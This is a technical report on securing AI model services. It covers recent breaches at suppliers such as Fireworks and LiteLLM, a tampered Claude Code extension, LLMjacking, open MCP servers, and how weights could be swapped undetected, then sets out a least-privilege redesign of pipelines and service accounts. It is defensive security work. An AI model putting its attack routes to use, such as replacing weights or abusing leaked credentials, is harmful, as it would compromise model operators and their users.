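
Hackers stole drivers' personal details, including driving licence information, from the ride-hailing company Uber. Notices in three US states list about 7,870 people, and Uber hasn't given a total. According to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026), Uber has found no misuse of the data so far.

The intruder read Uber's data a day after Fireworks had discovered the problem and started to contain it, so at least one stolen credential still worked. Uber's alerts never went off, probably because reading data with the supplier's valid credentials looked like the supplier's normal work. David says the data came from a cloud environment that Uber had built for the supplier, while Bureau of AI says it came from Uber's account with the supplier. If David is right, Uber could have limited what the supplier's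 identity could read and from which networks.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket of traces, which are records of what coding agents had done. Cursor hadn't removed all the credentials from the traces. The remaining ones led to Cursor's extension marketplace, and for about 11 hours the marketplace's cache served users a tampered version of the Claude Code extension.

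Fireworks' key opened only one bucket of old records, but whoever held the key could also use the permissions of each working credential in those records. The chatbot's request logs would pose the same risk if customers or agents had put passwords in their messages.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open models and to classify conversations for a feature called Insights (Notion, 2026). The intruders obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where they came from. But the text may still identify people, and Notion told affected customers to replace any password or key they had pasted into a chat.

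Notion disconnected from Fireworks the morning after the first warning and deleted its data there a day later. Neither step could remove a copy that the intruders had already made. The first warning mentioned only artificial test data, and Fireworks took until 6 November to add that customers' data might be involved, which is a reason to treat early statements about a breach as a minimum estimate of its scope.

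Braintrust, which helps companies test and monitor AI applications, had a similar problem in May. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that hackers got into one of Braintrust's AWS accounts and compromised the model provider keys that customers had stored with the company. Braintrust asked customers to replace them. Tight permissions in a customer's own cloud don't protect keys it has stored with a supplier.

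### Changes to the models themselves

An intruder could also change a model's answers, for example by replacing its weights. In July 2026 an intruder at Hugging Face stole cloud and cluster credentials and used them to move between clusters, but the company found no evidence of changes to its public models. Fireworks hasn't reported any change to a deployed model either.

Researchers have shown that such changes are possible. In a test on Vertex AI, Hadad swapped a customer's model file just before Google's service loaded it. Wiz found credentials at SAP that would have let an intruder replace the company's images. The researchers chose not to harm real customers, though the permissions in both cases would have allowed it.

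The closest real attacks changed software around the models. LiteLLM's malicious October release put credential-stealing code inside gateways, where a program could also have altered the models' answers. Cursor's tampered extension was on the user's side, in a tool that developers trust to edit code.

Money is one likely reason intruders haven't gone further. A thief can sell stolen model access the same day, while changing a model earns nothing by itself and may attract attention. That reasoning applies less to spies or saboteurs.

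Tampering with model weights is also hard to detect. A bill of $100,000 a day is hard to overlook, but a model with altered weights still loads and responds to requests. A company would notice only if it compared the files with a trusted hash, or if the outputs changed enough for someone to complain. The lack of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tampered with weights this way.

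### How common this route is

How common this route is depends on which break-ins one counts. In the LLMjacking cases that Google describes, intruders most often got in with stolen identity tokens. But across all kinds of company systems, intruders now start with a software flaw far more often than with a stolen credential.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the company's investigations during 2025. Verizon's yearly Data Breach Investigations Report pools data from many contributors, including police forces and incident-response companies. The 2026 edition analysed more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to Security Point Break (2026), and covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The table compares how intruders first got in.

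| Source | Break-ins counted | Software flaws | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | all investigations with a known entry route, 2025 | 32% | 9% stolen |
| Verizon | confirmed breaches, November 2024 to October 2025 | 31% | 13% abused |
| Mandiant | cloud break-ins, 2025 | 6% | 16% stolen |
| Google Cloud | Mandiant's cases in major cloud and online software services, second half of 2025 | 2% | 21% stolen |
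| Google Cloud | a subset of its own customers, second half of 2025 | 44.5% | 27.2% weak or missing |

Mandiant's cloud cases suggest that intruders rarely need a software flaw to enter a cloud account. More often, they deceive an employee by phone (23%), come through another company (17%) or use a stolen credential (16%). Google Cloud's figures for its own customers measure something different, although they appear to show the opposite. Most of the flaws they count were in applications that customers ran on Google's machines and hadn't updated, and cryptocurrency miners exploited many of those flaws. In the same figures, "weak or missing" credentials means easily guessed passwords or none at all, rather than leaked service account keys.

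Intruders can get into a model service by exploiting any flaws in its gateway or model servers, or by using a valid credential for its buckets or provider accounts.

The best-known evidence for the identity route is Google Cloud's finding that identity problems underlay 83% of Mandiant's cloud cases. That figure evidently covers much more than stolen keys, since stolen credentials, including those of both people and programs, accounted for only 21%. Another 21% involved a trusted outside company, 7% a misconfiguration and 3% a compromised software supply chain. These four groups total 52%, a rough upper limit for entry through machine identities, faulty pipelines and suppliers. The true share must be lower, because the total includes employees' passwords and many suppliers that have nothing to do with models.

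Counting only the first step of an intrusion also hides some of the damage that excess permissions do. Google Cloud describes a case in which thieves compromised a developer's machine through a supply chain attack, then used a pipeline's federated sign-in to gain full control of the company's cloud within 72 hours. A table of entry routes would presumably list the supply chain attack but not the pipeline. Similarly, an intruder who exploits a software flaw and then takes over a powerful service account would count under software flaws.

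Some comparisons between years are also unreliable. In the Verizon study, software flaws rose from 20% to 31% and overtook credential abuse for the first time, but part of the fall in credential abuse came from a change in Verizon's categories. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) quotes experts who warn against treating stolen credentials as a secondary problem.

Google Cloud's trend is even less stable. The share of break-ins that began with a software flaw rose from 2.9% in the first half of 2025 to 44.5% in the second. These percentages would fit samples of 34 and 81 incidents, in which case the 2.9% was a single break-in. A few widely exploited flaws late in the year could account for much of the change. Google suggests that its own protections may have pushed attackers away from weak credentials. That is possible, but the company has an interest in that explanation.

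All these studies appeared in 2026 but cover 2025 or earlier, so they leave out both LiteLLM compromises, the Fireworks break-ins and the large 2026 campaigns against pipelines. The share of attacks that begin in a pipeline could be higher in next year's editions.

### Software flaws and open endpoints

Some intruders reach a model service without a stolen credential or a faulty pipeline, for example by exploiting a flaw in the serving software. One publicly listed flaw is CVE-2026-42208 in the LiteLLM gateway, and Google expects criminals to exploit more flaws in this kind of software. An intruder who can run code in a gateway or read its database may get the provider keys directly, however narrow the gateway's permissions are.

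Mandiant counts a break-in as an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE number. A workflow that runs a stranger's code often has no CVE number, because the flaw is in one project's settings rather than in a product that others install. Mandiant may classify these break-ins as supply chain compromises or include them among the routes it doesn't list, so readers can't tell from the published shares how common they are.

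Other companies leave a model server open to the internet with no login. Techzine describes a January 2026 campaign of tens of thousands of attacks and says a marketplace called silver.inc was behind part of it. By the end of the month, 60% of the attack traffic came from what appeared to be a different group, which was looking for MCP servers. An open MCP server can be more useful to an intruder than an open model, because it may let them read files, query databases or run commands. Attack counts are a poor measure of break-ins, though, because one program can probe the same server thousands of times.

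Exposed interfaces accounted for only 4.9% of intrusions in Google Cloud's customer data for the second half of 2025. That figure covers every kind of service, and the share may well be higher for newer AI tools. Wiz's scan found enough poorly protected LiteLLM servers to suggest that open endpoints could rival stolen keys as a way in.

### Break-ins that the statistics miss

Incident-response companies see only the break-ins that someone notices and pays them to investigate. Mandiant's clients tend to be large organisations with serious problems. A start-up that loses $3,000 to a stolen model key will probably replace the key and dispute the bill without hiring an investigator. Caseloads therefore overstate the typical loss and may leave out the simplest form of LLMjacking almost entirely.

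Mandiant's percentages also include only cases in which investigators could identify the entry route, which could make credential theft look more or less common than it is. A login with a valid key looks like normal use, so some credential thefts may go unexplained and be left out. But Mandiant usually classes a case as credential theft when the first sign of trouble is a login with valid credentials, so a case would be misclassified if the intruder had erased evidence of an earlier exploit.

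The two Google reports agree about cloud break-ins partly because they count some of the same incidents. *M-Trends* and the second set of figures in *Cloud Threat Horizons* both draw on Mandiant's cases, and the second half of 2025 falls within the year that *M-Trends* covers, so the reports aren't independent evidence either. Verizon's larger pool depends less on one company's clients, but it covers every kind of business and can't be used to answer a question about model services.

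Published accounts of individual break-ins would help, but few companies release them. LiteLLM explained which key leaked and which permissions the intruder used. Fireworks has explained much less, and most of Google's LLMjacking victims remain anonymous. US states require companies to report stolen personal data, which is why details of Uber's loss became public within weeks. A company that loses only computing capacity usually has no duty to report it and good reason to keep quiet.

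The companies that publish reports of break-ins are also unusual. LiteLLM and Hugging Face depend on public trust in files that anyone can download, so they had to warn their users. A bank that runs a private model for its own staff has no outside users to warn. Intruders could get into the bank's systems by quite different routes, and public reports would hardly show it.

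## Least privilege applied to the whole path

The chatbot's serving account can reach six of the eight resources because the company set it up in a hurry. Redesigning the whole path cuts that to one. To do this, the company has to split jobs that share permissions, find out what each identity uses, and put the most important limits where no single identity can lift them.

### The chatbot's identities, redesigned

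One pipeline job currently tests the code, builds the image and uploads it. Every third-party package the job installs therefore runs with permission to write to the image registry. The redesign uses separate jobs for building, publishing and deploying.

The build job installs packages, runs tests and builds the image. It runs more outside code than any other job, so it gets a read-only pipeline token and no secrets.

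The publish job receives the finished image as a file, signs it and uploads it. It installs no packages and never starts the image, so a malicious package cannot run there. But the job will still sign an image that a package altered during the build.

The deploy job waits until a person approves it, then signs in to the deploy role and gives the cluster the hash of the image to run. The role can update a single deployment, in a namespace that holds only the chatbot. The gateway and the maintenance program run in other namespaces, because anyone who can change a deployment can run it under any service account in the same namespace.

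The cluster's admission controls reject any image that the publish job hasn't signed. They should also reject changes to a container's startup command. Otherwise, an intruder with the deploy role could start a signed image with their own command.

The serving account can read the chatbot's model bucket and nothing else. It doesn't need access to the image registry, because the nodes download images with their own credentials. The operator switches off the account's Kubernetes token, and also blocks pods from the metadata service so that code in the pod can't act as the node.

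The gateway account still has to read the provider keys, but each application's virtual key has a daily budget. Suppose the chatbot normally spends $200 a day and its budget is $300. A thief with the chatbot's virtual key can spend about $100 a day before its requests start to fail, which staff will notice. The budget doesn't limit a thief who takes the provider keys, so the company also needs a spending limit in each provider account.

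| Identity | Permissions | What a thief could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Build job | read the repository | put malicious code into the next image |
| Publish job | sign and upload images | publish a malicious image with a valid signature |
| Deploy role | update the chatbot's deployment | stop the chatbot, or bring back an old image with a known flaw |
| Serving account | read the chatbot's model bucket | copy the weights |
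| Gateway account | read provider keys, add log entries | run models up to the providers' limits |
| Weight-release job | write to the chatbot's model bucket | replace the weights |

### From six resources to one

The order in which the company removes permissions from the serving account affects how quickly its reach falls.

| Change | Resources the serving account can reach |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
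| Remove permission to upload images | 4 |
| Remove access to the other team's bucket | 3 |
| Remove access to the request logs | 2 |
| Let the nodes download images instead | 1 |

Removing the upload permission has the largest effect because it closes the route through the maintenance image. The company should also remove the account's write permission on its own model bucket. The count stays at one, and an intruder can still copy the weights but can no longer replace them.

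The permission to download images has moved to the nodes, so an attacker who breaks out of a container and takes over a node still gets it. The calculation also assumes that every server on the internal network requires a login before accepting commands, which SAP's installation server did not.

### Finding out what an identity needs

A new system can start from a table like the one above, but an old one rarely has a list of the permissions each identity uses. The company has to record what each identity does, remove the permissions it doesn't use, test the result, and repeat this when the code changes.

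Activity logs are most useful when each program has its own account, because they record the account and not the program. Removing an account should be reversible. Google Cloud advises customers to disable an unused service account for a while before deleting it. A re-enabled account keeps its permissions, but a new account with the same name as a deleted one starts with none.

D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, describe a tool from AWS that automates the removal. It looks for a new policy that satisfies this condition:

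```
requests in the log ⊆ requests the new policy allows ⊆ requests the old policy allows
```

The new policy must allow everything the identity did and nothing that the old policy denied. Many policies meet this condition, including the old one, so the tool picks the one that allows the least while keeping the old policy's structure. Without the structure requirement, the tightest policy would list only the logged requests and deny access to any file whose name was not in the log.

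In one example, a teacher lets assistants perform any action whose name begins with "Get" on anything in a storage bucket. According to the log, the assistants only downloaded files from the autumn term folder. The tool narrows the rule to downloads from that folder, so the assistants can still open files added to it later.

D'Antoni and colleagues tried the tool on 11 roles used in their organisation, with three months of logs for each. It removed 76% of the permitted actions on average, and at least half for every role. The tool needed at most half of the log for each role, but for one role, a policy based on the first 10% allowed only 62% of all the role's requests.

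The roles that needed more of the log spent the early part creating resources or writing data, and did other things later. A model service could easily show the same pattern, since a log from its launch week would contain many weight uploads and few of the tasks that come up once the service is running.

A policy generated from logs can still be too tight. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends using AWS's IAM Access Analyzer regularly, but suggests slightly loosening the policies the tool proposes. For the chatbot, loosening read access to harmless files adds little risk. Permissions to overwrite files or act as another account should stay tight, because they extend an intruder's reach the most.

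### Tasks that come once a year

Suppose the chatbot's company restores its model bucket from a backup once a year, on no fixed date. Because 90 days is about 25% of a year, there is about a 75% chance that a 90-day log will not include the restore.

If there are four such tasks on unrelated dates, the log misses three of them on average and has about a 0.4% chance of containing all four. A company that removes every permission not used in the log may discover during an emergency that it needed one of them.

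A full year of logs would include the restore, but the account would then hold permission to overwrite the weights all year for a task that takes perhaps four hours. Temporary elevated access suits rare tasks better, because the company grants the permission when someone needs it and it expires automatically. Granting it for four hours instead of all 8,760 hours in a year cuts the exposure time by a factor of 2,190. This helps only if the account can't approve its own requests, since an intruder who controlled the account could otherwise grant themselves the permission.

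A token broker, the separate token-issuing component that Google Cloud suggests, would suit the restore job. The broker is the only program that can use a supervisor account, which has permission to create tokens for the restore job's own account. Because the broker can obtain a token for every account it supervises, it is a valuable target and shouldn't share a machine with the model server. A program can also restrict a token before passing it on, for instance so that it gives access to only one bucket.

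### Policies derived from code

If the restore procedure is a program, its code shows which permissions it needs, even when nobody has run it for a year. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) presents a tool that reads an application's source code, finds each call to a cloud service, and looks up the permission that the call requires. In a test on 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand, the tool flagged 47.7% as having more permissions than they needed.

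The study also reports that developers could remove 99.65% of the permissions they had granted, but nearly all of these came from wildcards, such as "every action in this storage service". The 184 applications that use wildcards hold about 98% of the granted permissions in the study. The typical application is less extreme, with a median of nine permissions granted and one needed.

To check that the tighter policies work, Yeboah-Duako and Datta chose five applications and compared how each function behaved under its old and new policies. They report the same behaviour in 29 of 31 functions on a simulated version of AWS, and in 21 of 31 on the real one. The second figure is lower mainly because nine functions couldn't be tested on the real service. Of the 22 that could, 21 behaved as before, but six of those failed under both policies, which leaves 15 functions shown to work on AWS with fewer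 permissions.

The researchers count one failure across both environments as a real policy fault. The tool missed a cloud call that the function made through third-party software. Tools that analyze code have trouble with indirect calls like this one, while tools that analyze logs miss anything that didn't happen while the logs were being recorded. A company can use both and investigate each permission where their results differ.

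*ALPS* (Shin, Kim and Lee, 2026) goes further by enforcing the permissions it derives from a function's code. It uses a language model to insert checks into the function that block any cloud call those permissions don't cover. The system produced fully detailed policies for 94.8% of 8,322 functions on three clouds, though that figure doesn't measure whether the policies were correct. The checks added an average of 3.9 to 7.2 milliseconds, depending on the cloud.

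Shin and colleagues showed the inserted checks blocking one attack, in which a function used an excess permission to call another function and write to its database. Because these checks sit inside the function, an intruder who can run code there may be able to avoid them. A policy in the cloud account doesn't have that weakness, so the checks are best used in addition to one.

Some permissions are defined inside an application, such as which customer may open which conversation. *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with Restricter* (Wu, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tightens such rules when they are written in Amazon's policy language, Cedar. In its example, any reviewer for a conference can read any paper, but according to the access log, reviewers open only papers in their own field, so the tool adds that condition to the rule. The researchers deliberately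 loosened eight rules in two test systems, and the tool found a suitable general condition for six. For the chatbot, the same method might suggest limiting support staff to conversations from their own region.

### Permissions for each step of a job

Even a job with narrow permissions shares them among all its steps. Granite, the system from Moazen and colleagues, restricts each step separately, and existing workflows don't need rewriting. It works as follows:

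1. When a job starts, the runner hides the pipeline token from the steps and passes it to a controller in a separate container.
2. Before each step, the controller issues a random identifier that is valid only while the step runs. The step receives this identifier in place of the token.
3. The step's requests to GitHub go through the controller, which works out what permission each request needs.
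4. The controller compares this with the policy for that step and for the event that started the job.
5. If the policy allows the request, the controller swaps the identifier for the real token and forwards the request. If not, the step gets an error, which also appears in the job's log.

A step that goes around the controller gains nothing, because GitHub doesn't accept the identifier.

The developer gets a first draft of the policy by running the workflow in an observation mode that records requests without blocking them. The permissions an action needs can depend on the event that triggers the workflow. For example, tj-actions/changed-files needs to read pull requests when a pull request starts the job, but it needs no permission when a push does.

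Granite blocked all ten attacks that had worked on an ordinary runner, including some that also tried to read the real token, reuse another step's identifier or bypass the controller. In a typical over-privileged job, six steps could write to the repository but only one needed to, so Granite removed write access from the other five.

To test compatibility, Moazen and colleagues ran 48 jobs on both runners. Thirty-nine worked on both, and eight failed on both for reasons such as a missing image. The remaining job needed control of the machine's container software, which Granite blocks because a step could use it to break out. The sample left out jobs that need another service's secrets, so it provides little evidence about deployment jobs.

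Enforcement slowed steps by 7.9% on average, which adds about 47 seconds to a ten-minute job. Observation mode slowed them by 16.5%, but a project needs that mode only when it changes a workflow.

Granite protects only the pipeline token, not stored secrets or the signed statements used for federated sign-in, so a compromised step in the chatbot's deploy job could still sign in to the deploy role. A malicious step can also alter a file that a later step commits with its own legitimate permission. Building, publishing and deploying therefore still need separate jobs. Granite also runs only on a company's own runners, although it uses each one for a single job.

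### Limits that one identity can't lift

Narrow permissions protect a system only as well as it controls who can widen them. At LiteLLM in October, strict approval rules stopped the intruder from merging a change until the intruder used an organisation owner's token to override the rules.

Cloud providers let a company set limits above individual projects or accounts. Google Cloud's setting that blocks automatic Editor roles is one example, and someone who controls a single project normally can't undo it. The chatbot's company could use such a limit to stop any pipeline role from creating new roles. The same limit would have stopped the intruder UNC6426 from using a pipeline role to create an administrator.

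Two-person approval protects against the theft of one person's credentials. Suppose ten developers can each change the release repository alone, and each has a 1% chance per year of having a credential stolen. The chance that a thief gets at least one is 9.6% a year. If every change needs two people, the thief needs credentials from two developers, and the chance falls to about 0.4%.

This calculation assumes that the thefts are unrelated, but at LiteLLM the intruder took both engineers' tokens from the same pipeline. Two-person approval works much better if the second approval requires something that isn't stored with the first engineer's credentials, such as a physical device.

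Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Megalodon campaign, which planted workflows in more than 5,500 repositories in May 2026, targeted repositories with weak branch protection. This suggests that approval rules divert attackers to other repositories, but it doesn't show how many attacks the rules would stop if every repository had them.

An owner can change all of these rules, so a company should have few owners. According to Wang, during its response in October, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account, which it temporarily made an owner. That was sensible in an emergency, but in normal times two or three owners are safer than one, because a sole owner may be unavailable when needed.

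### Official guidance and laboratory rules

Much of this redesign follows US government advice. *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023), published by the National Security Agency and CISA, recommends two-person approval for all code updates, short-lived credentials, and signatures that the pipeline checks at every stage. It also recommends separating duties, since developers who submit code don't need permission to change the build environment, and engineers who run the builds don't need to write to the source code.

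For details, NSA and CISA refer readers to NIST and OWASP. The NIST document is a general catalogue of security controls, with separate entries for separation of duties and least privilege. The OWASP list covers risks specific to pipelines, including weak access controls and attackers who insert their own commands into a build. A company could use the OWASP list to look for faults and the NIST catalogue to show an auditor what it has done about them.

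The two-person rule in the NSA and CISA guidance covers code. The October attack on LiteLLM shows that a company should also apply it to repository settings and release approvals.

CISA issued more specific advice in 2026, after attackers compromised GitHub through Nx Console, a code editor extension. *Supply Chain Compromises Impact Nx Console and GitHub Repositories* tells affected organisations to undo unauthorised changes, especially those made by automated accounts, and to replace every secret their pipelines could access. Least privilege makes replacing secrets much less work, since a job like the chatbot's new build job has none.

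AI companies also publish their own rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and includes procedures for risk reports and their external review. When it released version 3.0 in February, Anthropic (2026) described the policy as a voluntary framework, so outsiders can't enforce it the way a regulator enforces a law.

The website AI for Less Suffering, which collects quotations from AI companies' documents, quotes Anthropic as requiring multi-party authorization and mandatory code review. The quotation appears under the heading "Access control for model weights" and probably comes from the safeguards that Anthropic outlined in October 2024 for models that cross certain capability thresholds.

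Multi-party authorization suits employees who want to copy or export weights. It can't apply directly to a serving account, which has to read the weights whenever a new pod starts, often with nobody present to approve the read. Code review partly compensates by giving a second person control over what runs under the serving account.

### Costs and remaining weaknesses

Least privilege can't prevent the misuse of permissions that an identity needs. The redesigned serving account can still copy the weights, and no narrower set of permissions would let it do its job. The company therefore needs other controls, such as accepting requests to the model bucket only from the cluster's own network and blocking the model servers from sending data to unknown addresses.

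Narrow permissions make misuse easier to spot because they make an account's normal behavior predictable. If an account reads only one bucket, and only when a pod starts, a request at any other time or for anything else should trigger an alert.

Narrow rules also cause failures, which gives developers a good reason to grant too much access. A missing permission can stop a release within minutes, and everyone can see whose change caused it, while an excess permission causes no trouble unless an intruder uses it.

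A company can limit breakage by trying each new policy in a test system first and making permissions quick to restore. The measurements suggest breakage is manageable, since half of a three-month log was enough for all 11 AWS roles. But those roles came from AWS itself, and a small company with poor logs may find the work harder.

Teams may relax even good rules during a busy week, as LiteLLM did with its release approval. Banning exceptions would be unrealistic because urgent security fixes sometimes can't wait, so it is better to make exceptions narrow and give them an end date. LiteLLM, for example, could have authorised one more person with a physical device for that week.

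The most serious objection is that nobody has shown directly how much least privilege reduces break-ins. Studies of these tools count the permissions they removed or the staged attacks they blocked. None followed companies over time to see whether those with narrower permissions suffered fewer or smaller losses. Such a study would be difficult because companies that manage permissions carefully probably do other things well too.

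Real incidents offer some indirect evidence about the effect of least privilege. The ChainDrop malware found no repository secrets to steal in Backstage's pipeline. At the logistics group in Singapore, least privilege kept the attacker from getting administrator rights in production, but the attacker could still run models there.
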